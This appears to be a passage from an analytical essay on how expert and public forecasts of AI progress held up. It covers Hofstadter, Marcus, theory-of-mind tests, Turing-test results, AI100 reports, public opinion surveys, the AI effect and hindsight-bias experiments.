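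Little more than a week after the interview appeared, Hofstadter published another piece in *The Atlantic*. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), he examined a passage that GPT-4 had written in his voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and called it "a travesty". The article and the interview were so different that one commenter on the transcript wondered whether the interview was a fake.

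A person can think GPT-4's prose is bad and also be frightened by how fast it is improving. Editors printed the complaints about quality, but the fear was mostly voiced in private meetings until 2023, nine years after the talk at Google. *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, a newspaper column about the reversal, reports that the 2018 essay had made its author happy because it suggested that machines were nowhere near replacing a good human translator. Anyone inferring what cognitive scientists expected from their publications alone would miss this fear, and we don't know how many others had doubts they did not publish.

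He seems to have stayed sceptical about chatbot consciousness. In the interview he wondered whether GPT-4 might deserve the word "I". But he was unpersuaded when a reader later wrote to him, convinced of having seen signs of consciousness in a chatbot, according to Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious*. He receives many such emails. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published his reply to this one.

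### Marcus

Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, has been more consistent than Hofstadter and more willing to commit himself. In August 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published tests in which GPT-3 completed short stories. In one, a person absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it and drinks it. In GPT-3's completion, the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 wrote fluently but had no reliable grasp of how the world works.

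That claim was about an existing system, and it was fair. Marcus made his forecast in March 2022, in an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger networks would not produce real comprehension, and that progress required combining them with explicit symbols and rules. PaLM appeared the following month and ChatGPT eight months after that. A reader who had taken the title as a guide to what larger networks could do in the next few years would have been badly misled, although Marcus could answer that neither system is fully reliable.

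The clearest miss concerns mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict how far AI would soon get in mathematics. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fifteen months later AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The median AI researcher had been just as wrong as Marcus, but few researchers had called the idea a fantasy.

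Marcus also offered a bet that is still open. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus listed five things that he bet AI would still be unable to do by then: understand a film, understand a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI could do at least three, but he did not accept the bet. It is better than most statements in this literature because it has a date and a threshold. Two of the five items, code and proofs, are in the areas where AI has since improved fastest, while the kitchen item depends on robots, which have improved more slowly.

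### Do language models have a theory of mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know. The standard test for it is the false-belief task. For example, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and a child has to say what someone who has read the label but never seen inside thinks is in the bag. Children usually begin to answer "chocolate" at around four.

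Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in early 2023 that recent language models could pass such tasks, and suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied with small changes to the stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed the label. Ullman argued that such mistakes should count for more than a high average score, since a child who understood the situation would not make them.

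Kosinski then made the test harder. The version published in 2024 had 40 tasks, each with control stories in which the character knew the truth, for example because the container was open, and a reversed copy of every story with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly in all eight versions. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as well as six-year-olds do, while models from before 2022 solved none. This partly answers Ullman's objection, because a model that simply repeated the label would fail the controls, but it cannot show that GPT-4 would answer correctly after every possible alteration.

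*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on a set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did poorly at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing a crucial fact. Llama 2 did better than people on that test, but follow-up questions showed that its higher score did not reflect better understanding. GPT-4 could usually work out what the speaker probably knew but avoided committing to an answer, while Llama 2 tended to say that the speaker did not know, which was the right answer every time.

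So the same score can come from a skill or a habit, and a low score can come from caution. None of these psychologists gave a date, so there are no forecasts to grade. But the dispute does show that findings of the form "language models cannot do this" tend to go out of date quickly. Ullman's examples came from the best public model of January 2023, and GPT-4 came out that March.

### Turing's forecast

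In 1950 the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In the original version, according to AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the machine had to do as well as a man at pretending to be a woman. Turing expected that in about 50 years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

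He was close on the storage, since an ordinary home computer had about that much memory in 2000. But no program came near the standard.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a close version of Turing's imitation game for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants, some students and some recruited online, held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was which. Jones and Bergen also told some of the models to act as a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

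| System | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | 79% |

Four of the six systems meet Turing's condition that the last column be 70% or less, including two that had no persona. With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Turing was therefore about 25 years too early, and the machines needed much more storage than he thought. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits, some 6,500 times his figure.

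ELIZA works by turning the user's words back into questions, and 23% of interrogators still took it for a person, so a five-minute chat is an easy test. Interrogators most often made small talk, which the persona was good at.

Turing also expected that by the end of the twentieth century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Hofstadter and Marcus still disputed claims that machines think more than 20 years later.

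A bet on a much stricter version of the test is still running. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as most of the people. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a life, which is close to what Hofstadter had written about Chopin.

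### The AI100 panels, 2021 and 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of researchers the same questions every five years. Most panelists are computer scientists, but the 2021 panel included the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman and Mitchell, who attended the 2014 Google meeting with Hofstadter. The panel's report came out 14 months before ChatGPT and reads as a careful account of what insiders thought at the time.

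AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* credited language models with news stories, poems, computer code and other text that people often could not distinguish from human writing. It also said that the models lacked "deep understanding", which fundamentally limited their use in many sensitive applications, and that much of the skill in using them lay in finding situations where incomplete mastery was still useful. On the Turing test, the panel judged GPT-3 unreliable, especially in long passages or "an interactive setting". OpenAI worked on the weakness in interactive settings to make ChatGPT.

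The panel also cited the research on scaling laws. But it said that many people believed major advances would need something else, and that robust generalisation would probably require combining statistical methods with symbolic reasoning, which was also Marcus's position. Its open challenges included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for which it gave no date, and a machine scientist capable of Nobel-level discoveries, for which the proposers had set a target of 2050. AI reached the first in 2025.

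The panel had a reasonable basis for its doubts. It observed that the optimistic forecasts made in 2016 about self-driving cars had failed, and people who have just seen such promises fail will naturally discount new ones.

The third report appeared on 10 November 2026 under Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the panel admits its predecessor did not foresee ChatGPT. The panel attributes nearly all the progress since 2021 to scaling, and estimates that the cost of developing a leading model has risen from about $5 million to about $500 million. According to Smith, the report names mathematics, software development and the creative industries as fields that people had thought were beyond AI's reach. A Stanford seminar on the report, Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), was due to examine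 why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go.

Yet the new report also says that scaling is reaching its limits, because good training text is scarce and costs are becoming prohibitive, and that progress will depend more on efficient algorithms and on systems that reason before answering. That may be right, but a similar group of people made the same kind of judgment in 2021 and was wrong. The panel does hedge this time, warning that its report will be out of date by the time anybody reads it and that, if the pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

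### Psychologists as users

Practising psychologists adopted AI tools faster than the essayists revised their views. In the American Psychological Association's annual survey of practitioners, the share who had used AI tools in their work in the previous 12 months rose from 29% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, and monthly use rose from 11% to 29%. Most of this was office work such as writing emails and summarising documents, so it is weak evidence of what psychologists think AI understands. More than nine in ten also had concerns, most often about breaches of patients' data.

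Researchers went further and used language models in place of human subjects. In *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real respondents to American political surveys and asked it to answer as each person would. The answers were similar enough to those of the matching groups that the researchers proposed using such "silicon samples" as a research tool. Danica Dillon and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments of 464 situations with people's average judgments and found a correlation of 0.95.

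Correlating with people's average answers is a weak test of whether a model can replace human participants, though, because much of psychology is about how people differ. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as survey respondents. Its averages were close to the real ones, but its answers varied too little and the relationships between them were often wrong. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, and so did running the same prompt a few months later, after the model had changed, which makes such studies hard to repeat.

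Other psychologists object that the method is circular. A model trained on the internet has probably been trained on the classic experiments and their results, so it may be repeating a finding when it reproduces one. Researchers can rule this out by testing the model on unpublished experiments, but somebody then has to run those on people anyway, at least until researchers trust the model enough. Even then, they could trust it only for the kinds of people and questions they had tested, and a researcher usually wants a new sample because the question is new.

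## Surveys of the public: expected dates, use and concern

The main American survey from before ChatGPT's release shows that the public expected advanced AI sooner than AI researchers did. This is evidence against the idea that ChatGPT taught the public what researchers already knew.

### A 54% chance by 2028

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a June 2018 YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that beat the median person at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", and asked respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for people, such as jury service. Respondents used a slider to show how likely they thought HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. About 13% said they didn't know.

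The table gives the median answers, along with those from a pilot that Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

| Chance of machines this capable within | All respondents, 2018 | Respondents with a computer science or engineering degree, 2018 | Pilot, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| 20 years | 70% | 70% | 62% |
| 50 years | 88% | 73% | 83% |

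GovAI's chapter *High-level machine intelligence* also combines the public's answers using the curve-averaging method that AI Impacts used for researchers. The average reaches 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers surveyed in 2016.

Other surveys had found gaps in the same direction. GovAI cites one by Toby Walsh, in which the median AI expert gave 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave 2039.

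### Why the public's date was so early

Zhang and Dafoe set a lower bar for HLMI than the researchers' survey did. They asked when machines would beat the median person at almost all tasks, while the researchers were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. GovAI doubts that this explains much of the gap in dates, because the gap is so large. But the researchers' own 2016 dates for HLMI and for full automation of labour were 75 years apart, so a difference in wording could account for a 35-year gap.

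GovAI also argues that the 2017 pilot used the researchers' definition and still produced early dates. However, the pilot wording it prints describes computer systems that can operate "with the intelligence of an average human being", which is also less demanding than the researchers' definition. The pilot does show that the early dates were not peculiar to one sample, but it doesn't settle how the definition affected them.

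People may also have given a middling answer because they had no opinion. In the 2018 survey, about 41% of respondents put the ten-year chance of HLMI between 40% and 80%. Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely 15 global disasters were within ten years, each defined as something that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The average probability for each disaster was between 45% and 69%, and the average across all 15 was 56%, almost the same as the 54% for HLMI. The public's percentages for extinction risk in the XPT also depended heavily on the answer format.

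The answers for longer periods look less like indifference. Of the 2,000 respondents, 823 put the chance of HLMI within 50 years above 95%, so many people did expect it eventually. Still, someone who has answered 54% for ten years has to give a higher figure for 20 years and a higher one again for 50, which may explain much of the rise.

Lack of information probably played a part too. Only 10% of the people whom Zhang and Dafoe asked to rate American AI research called it the best in the world, and 23% didn't know how it compared. The survey covered far more than HLMI, and the median respondent finished it in 13 minutes. But knowing more about computers made only a small difference. The 195 respondents with a computer science or engineering degree gave almost the same answers as everyone else for 10 and 20 years, and were noticeably more doubtful only for 50 years.

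### Whether this was foresight

The public's combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by now, and it has not arrived. AI systems can handle the example in Zhang and Dafoe's definition, the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Stanford figure that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Anyone who gave HLMI a 50% chance by now has a Brier score of 0.25. The researchers of 2016 have a better score because they gave it a lower chance.

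The public's forecast could still prove closer than the researchers'. If HLMI arrives in 2035, the public's date of 2026 will be nine years too early and the researchers' 2016 forecast of 2061 will be 26 years too late, though the two groups were responding to different definitions of HLMI.

Even then it would be hard to credit the public with foresight, because someone who gives about 50% to everything will have given a high probability to any event that surprises the experts. On the list of global disasters, respondents gave the spread of infectious diseases 50% and the use of weapons of mass destruction 49%. A useful forecast would have given diseases a clearly higher probability than weapons, because Covid-19 arrived within two years and no use of such weapons has since harmed a tenth of humanity.

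Respondents also didn't seem to connect HLMI with its consequences for jobs. Zhang and Dafoe asked different groups whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate within 10, 20 or 50 years. The share who disagreed was 53% for 10 years and 54% for 50 years. Yet the median estimated chance that machines would outperform people at almost every economically relevant task rose from 54% within 10 years to 88% within 50. Someone could believe in such machines and still expect new jobs for people. But if respondents had worked out what the machines would mean for employment, the two answers would probably have moved together at least a little.

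The early date seems to result mostly from a low threshold and a default answer. People might well have given much the same answer if asked the same question in 1998.

### The dates after ChatGPT

Few pollsters have asked the public for dates more than once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on public opinion about AI are rare and that most surveys are single snapshots. One exception is a YouGov series that has surveyed about 1,000 American adults twice a year since January 2021. According to Our World in Data's data notes (2026), YouGov asks whether robots are already more intelligent than people, will be in the future or never will be, but does not ask when.

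The best series of public forecasts with dates comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes towards animals and AI. In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, it asks Americans, "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient?" Sentience is the capacity to have feelings or experiences, which is different from the ability to do people's work. Unlike HLMI, sentience may never be settled by an observable event, so these forecasts probably can't be scored, but they can still show whether opinion moved.

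In the first round of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, held in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 1,232 adults gave a median answer of ten years (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022). In the second round, in April and May 2023, 1,169 adults gave a median of five years (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023). The expected wait had halved, but the expected date had moved only about three and a half years earlier, from late 2031 to spring 2028. AI researchers moved their HLMI date about 12 years earlier over nearly the same period, though their date had been much further away to begin with.

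Even three and a half years may overstate the change, which was not statistically significant. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in responses can move the median by years. If 49% of respondents say five years or less and the next higher answer is ten, the median is ten. If two more people in every hundred say five instead, the median drops to five.

The instructions also changed. In 2021 respondents typed 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was, and in 2023 these codes were swapped. Someone who mistakenly typed 0 to mean "now" in 2021 would have been counted as a "never" and left out of the median. In 2023 the same answer would have counted as zero years. The swap could therefore have made the median earlier without anyone changing their mind, although nobody knows how many people made this mistake.

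Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 measures across the two rounds and found significant changes in nine. Americans felt more threatened by AI, thought existing systems more capable of analytical thinking and considered sentient AI more likely within 100 years. They also reported hearing and reading more about AI, which may affect the dates they expect. In 2021, people's exposure to stories and information about AI predicted their answers to seven of the nine questions about the future, while owning a robot or an AI device predicted none. If that still holds, the dates people expect depend more on what they read and watch than on what they have used.

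AIMS asked for a number of years, with no slider or percentages, and people still gave early dates, so the slider can't fully explain Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 result. Respondents to a 2023 Public First poll also gave early dates, on average expecting human-level AI between 2023 and 2029.

For the third round, in late 2024, the Sentience Institute surveyed 1,099 people from its usual nationally representative panels and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that the two groups differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the representative group, 17% thought sentient AI already existed, compared with 11% on Prolific, although the Prolific respondents were more than twice as likely to have had a conversation with an AI. Since two samples taken in the same weeks could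 differ this much, small shifts between polls by different companies are weak evidence that opinion has changed.

According to the same report, the American public expects general intelligence, superintelligence and sentient AI within two to five years. Counting from the most recent of the three survey rounds, that means by 2029.

In April and May 2026, members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting panel, estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Combined with the AIMS figures, this would mean Americans expect superintelligence about eight years before AI can reliably do a software engineer's day of work.

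The two samples consist of different people, and LEAP's public members are mostly people who had been especially engaged in earlier research, weighted to match the population. But the likelier reason for the apparent contradiction is the type of question. The public gives earlier dates than experts for sweeping milestones, such as human-level or sentient AI, but later dates for specific achievements with a number attached, as it also did for FrontierMath and for AI matching superforecasters. People may associate "superintelligence" with films, while eight hours of expert programming sounds difficult. The 2018 result shows only half of this pattern.

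### Use

People started using conversational systems much faster than they revised their forecast dates. The first nationally representative American survey of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), cited by Margondai and colleagues, found that 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release. That is nearly double the share who had adopted the personal computer three years after its introduction, and higher than the internet's share at a comparable stage.

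The comparison somewhat favors generative AI. Early personal computers were expensive and had few uses at home, whereas most people could use ChatGPT for free on a device and connection they already had. The result also depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-3's release in 2020 would more than double the time generative AI took to reach the same share. The figures do show that people were willing to try a free and easy product very quickly.

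Regular use grew more slowly. According to Pew Research Center figures in the same paper, 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. By then, 31% of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. The late 2024 AIMS round suggests less contact. Only 29% of its representative sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the listed experiences. These figures may be lower partly because people don't think of typing a question into a chatbot as a conversation, and because AIMS included adults over 64.

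Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), a poll presentation from six months after ChatGPT's release, reports that how much American adults said they knew about AI, and how often they thought they interacted with it each day, had changed little over two years. This suggests that ChatGPT did not immediately transform public understanding. Most of the early reaction probably came from a minority who had tried it and from people who had read about it.

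### Concern

Americans were wary of advanced AI well before capable chatbots were available. In the 2018 survey, 34% expected HLMI to be harmful on balance and 27% expected it to be good. Slightly more people supported developing it (31%) than opposed it (27%), while for AI in general, 41% were in support and 22% were opposed.

If habituation occurs, worry should fade as people encounter AI every day without anything terrible happening to them. Four organisations have repeated questions that allow a rough check. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac (2026) asks whether AI will reduce the number of job opportunities, and AIMS asks about a ban on developing sentient AI.

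| Answer | Period | Change | Does it fit habituation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 2021 to latest wave | 37% to 50% | No |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 2021 to late 2024 | 58% to 66% | No |
| AI does more harm than good | 2023 to 2025 | 40% to 31% | Yes |
| AI does more harm than good | 2025 to 2026 | 31% to 39% | No |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | April 2025 to March 2026 | 56% to 70% | No |

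Only Gallup's figures from 2023 to 2025 fit the idea that Americans were getting used to AI, with concern falling nine points as use spread. Over the following year, concern rose by nearly as much. Gallup concludes that improving attitudes have lost momentum and that Americans have not become more comfortable with the technology. The rise was especially marked among young adults, who are unlikely to be the people with the least experience of AI.

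The 13-point rise in concern in Pew's surveys is the clearest evidence against habituation, because it covers a long period that includes ChatGPT's release. Only 10% now say they are more excited than concerned. But comparing 2021 with the latest wave doesn't show how concern changed in between. It could have jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then partly fallen as people got used to the technology.

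The Quinnipiac question measures a prediction more than a feeling. Getting used to chatbots gives people no reason to change their forecast about the job market, but news of layoffs does. The 14-point rise in under a year is consistent with people revising their expectations, and over the same period the share expecting AI to create jobs fell from 13% to 7%.

People also appear to dislike the speed of change. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* at the end of May, 65% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% said the pace was about right and 1% said it was too slow. Adults under 45 were somewhat more likely to accept the pace than older adults, 28% against 18%. A single poll can't show a trend, but these answers suggest that Americans have not stopped noticing AI.

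A more basic problem with testing habituation this way is that AI in 2026 differs from the AI people met in 2021 or 2022. When Pew first asked about AI in daily life, most respondents would have been thinking of recommendations and voice assistants. By the latest wave, they could have been thinking of a program that does part of their job. Someone might be used to chatbots that write emails but alarmed by newer systems, and can give only one answer covering both.

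Use and concern can also rise together, because people use things that worry them, such as cars and social media, when those things are useful or an employer expects it. Rapid uptake is therefore poor evidence of emotional adaptation, though people often cite it as such.

### What repeated polls can't show about individuals

All the series in the table are repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. They show how the population's average answer changed, but not whether any given person's answer changed or in which direction.

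Pew's figures, for example, would be consistent with habituation among the people who use AI most. Suppose 30% of adults are regular users and the groups stay the same. If concern falls from 40% to 30% among regular users and rises from 36% to 59% among everyone else, the overall share goes from 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 36 = 37% to 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 59 = 50%. These totals match Pew's, but in this invented population regular users became less concerned on average, and the whole increase came from people with little contact with AI.

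Splitting each poll into users and non-users would help less than it seems to, because the group of users changes over time. People who tried ChatGPT in its first months were probably more enthusiastic than people who started because their employer bought it. As reluctant people join, average concern among users could rise even if every user is becoming less concerned.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asked the same people in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The average forecast rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and only 0.07 among the public (from 7.18 to 7.25).

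The public's expectations barely changed during months when forecasters noticeably changed theirs. This slow updating doesn't show whether the same people became more or less worried. Individual forecasts also changed more than the averages did. Among participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Surveys of two separate samples would have shown only a slight rise.

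## Experiments on what people think is human and what they remember expecting

Researchers can measure how far someone's forecast moved by asking the same question twice, but people rarely check such records of their own forecasts. They judge from memory how much conversational systems surprised them. A failed forecast can come to look better than it was if people decide that what the machine did was never very significant, which is one form of the AI effect, or if they wrongly remember having expected it, which is hindsight bias. The evidence for hindsight bias is much stronger.

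### Solved problems lose their standing

The AI effect began as an observation about the field. In *Machines Who Think*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that people stopped treating a problem as evidence of intelligence once a program solved it, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. A shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is known as Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler.

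In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawley (2019) writes that many researchers once counted speech recognition as AI, but people who talk to their phones every day may think of it as just a tool. Familiarity, rather than wounded pride, may explain the change. Hawley quotes the novelist Douglas Adams's joke that anything already in the world when you are born seems ordinary, while anything invented after you turn 35 seems against the natural order until it has been around for about ten years. The label can also expand to cover older methods. Scientists fitted curves to data for centuries before some began calling it AI when the term became fashionable.

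These anecdotes are mostly about which machines people call intelligent. Psychologists can use experiments to test whether people also change their view of themselves.

### Santoro and Monin's studies

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, began with the reaction to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. They noticed that conversations about it tended to drift to what AI could not yet do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They drew a possible explanation from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. People who see AI as a rival group may change their criteria for being human to exclude it.

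Santoro and Monin's five studies had 5,111 participants in all. For the first, they listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small on ten "shared" attributes, including using language and logic, remembering, recognising faces and forecasting the future, and large on ten "distinctive" ones, such as having beliefs, a personality, a sense of humour, morals and relationships.

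In the second study, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. The other three studies examined alternative explanations, including that any human-like description of a non-human thing would have the same effect and that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted. The effect persisted, and telling people that AI was advancing was enough to produce it.

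Accounts of this work often omit that participants who read about AI did not rate the shared attributes as any less essential. Santoro and Monin had predicted lower ratings, so the theory that people drop a rival's strengths from their definition of humanity was only half right. In an article, Simmons reports the failed prediction but also says people's sense of human nature "narrowed", which the ratings do not support. For example, if ratings on a seven-point scale stayed at 5.0 for logic and rose from 5.5 to 5.8 for personality, logic would fall further behind personality, but people would still consider it as essential as before.

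An experiment with about 400 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of only a fifth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant result in a study this large doesn't show that anyone's idea of humanity changed much. Participants also gave their ratings right after reading, so the effect may have been short-lived.

If McCorduck was right, a person could excuse a missed forecast by saying that the task had never required intelligence. Participants in these experiments did not do this, since logic and language kept their importance. But the experiments were not a good test of her claim, because the shared list was mostly things machines had done for years, such as detecting sounds and sensing temperatures. Anyone inclined to downgrade those abilities had probably done so long before the study. A better test would follow an ability that AI acquires between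 two rounds of questions. Humour may have been such an ability.

### After ChatGPT

Santoro and Monin write in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They ask whether people who now use such systems routinely still feel threatened by the next advance. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment, but two related studies suggest the results could be different today.

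In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), participants rated their own agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) before and after seeing a language model's responses. Afterwards, they rated themselves higher on both but saw both as less unique to humans. This doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because an attribute can be essential to people without being unique to them. Having a heart is one example. But the result suggests that contact with a fluent machine makes people less inclined to see an ability as unique to humans.

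Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that people attribute a human-like mind to machines with social and emotional skills, and then judge real people, particularly employees, as less human. They call this assimilation, the opposite of the contrast that social identity theory predicts. When the machine's abilities seemed very unlike a person's, they found contrast instead. Santoro and Monin's participants read articles about AI, whereas people in 2026 can talk with AI systems and get comfort from them, so assimilation may now be the more common reaction. This is a guess that rerunning the original experiment could test.

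### When the downgrade is justified

People often accuse critics of AI of moving the goalposts. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) presents their argument that flawless conversation and translation would have been unquestioned signs of intelligence before computers managed them. It also gives the reply that new tests may reflect a better understanding of what intelligence is.

Chess is the strongest example in support of the reply. Suppose someone believes that a machine with general intelligence would have a 90% chance of becoming world champion, and one without it a 1% chance. Learning that a machine has won should then multiply that person's odds that it has general intelligence by 90. But Deep Blue won by fast search and could only play chess. The person might therefore raise the second figure from 1% to 60%, and a win would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. They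 would be right to say that chess has become a poor test of general intelligence.

The argument depended on knowing that Deep Blue could only play chess. It is harder to make about a system that converses, translates, writes software and proves theorems, because the critic has to explain away each ability separately. In Simmons's article, Monin complains about the refrain that AI is only mimicry and pattern matching, since people also learn by imitation. Critics who use a criterion that would disqualify people too are probably protecting a conclusion.

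It also helps if the critic publishes the next test before a machine passes it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles intended to measure intelligence rather than skill. He reasoned that enough training can produce skill at almost any known task. OpenAI's o3 partly solved ARC in 2024. Because the test came first, anyone who had endorsed it had to count o3's result as evidence or explain what was wrong with the test.

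Another common objection is that machines succeed by brute force. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* replies that evolution also used brute force to produce the brain. This is a better defense of language models than of Deep Blue, because a language model does most of its searching in training, as evolution did before we were born, while Deep Blue searched during the game.

Even when people are right to downgrade an ability, their earlier forecast was still wrong. Those who thought, as Hofstadter did, that a champion chess program would need general intelligence based their forecast on a mistaken theory. Giving up the theory is sensible, but they learn from the mistake only if they remember having held the theory.

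### Remembered predictions of Nixon's trips

Before President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union that May, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave students at two Israeli universities a list of 15 possible outcomes of one of the trips and asked them to estimate the probability of each. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once and the Americans and Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme.

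In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) went back to the same students without warning, between two weeks and several months after a trip, and asked them to fill in the questionnaire again with the probabilities they had given the first time. Students who had forgotten were to give the probabilities they would have given on the eve of the trip. Fischhoff and Beyth shuffled the outcomes so that nobody could rely on remembering, say, the last three answers. Afterwards, they asked which events the students thought had happened. This proved necessary because the students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had happened.

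They counted students as biased if more of their answers had shifted towards what they believed had happened than away from it. For events the students thought had happened, about three quarters were biased. The figure was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months, a difference just short of statistical significance. For events they thought had not happened, the share was 57%, which could be due to chance.

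The values below come from lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median remembered probability at each level of original probability.

| Original probability | Remembered, if the student thought it happened | Remembered, if the student thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 26% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 70% | 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

Ordinary forgetting explains part of this, since people who cannot remember an extreme answer tend to guess nearer the middle. But forgetting would affect both columns alike. Students first put two events at 30%, then remembered those estimates as 39 points apart, depending on whether they thought the event had happened. The figures are rough because some of the medians rest on five or fewer judgments.

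As a result, the past seemed less surprising to the students than it had been. By their own account, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened.

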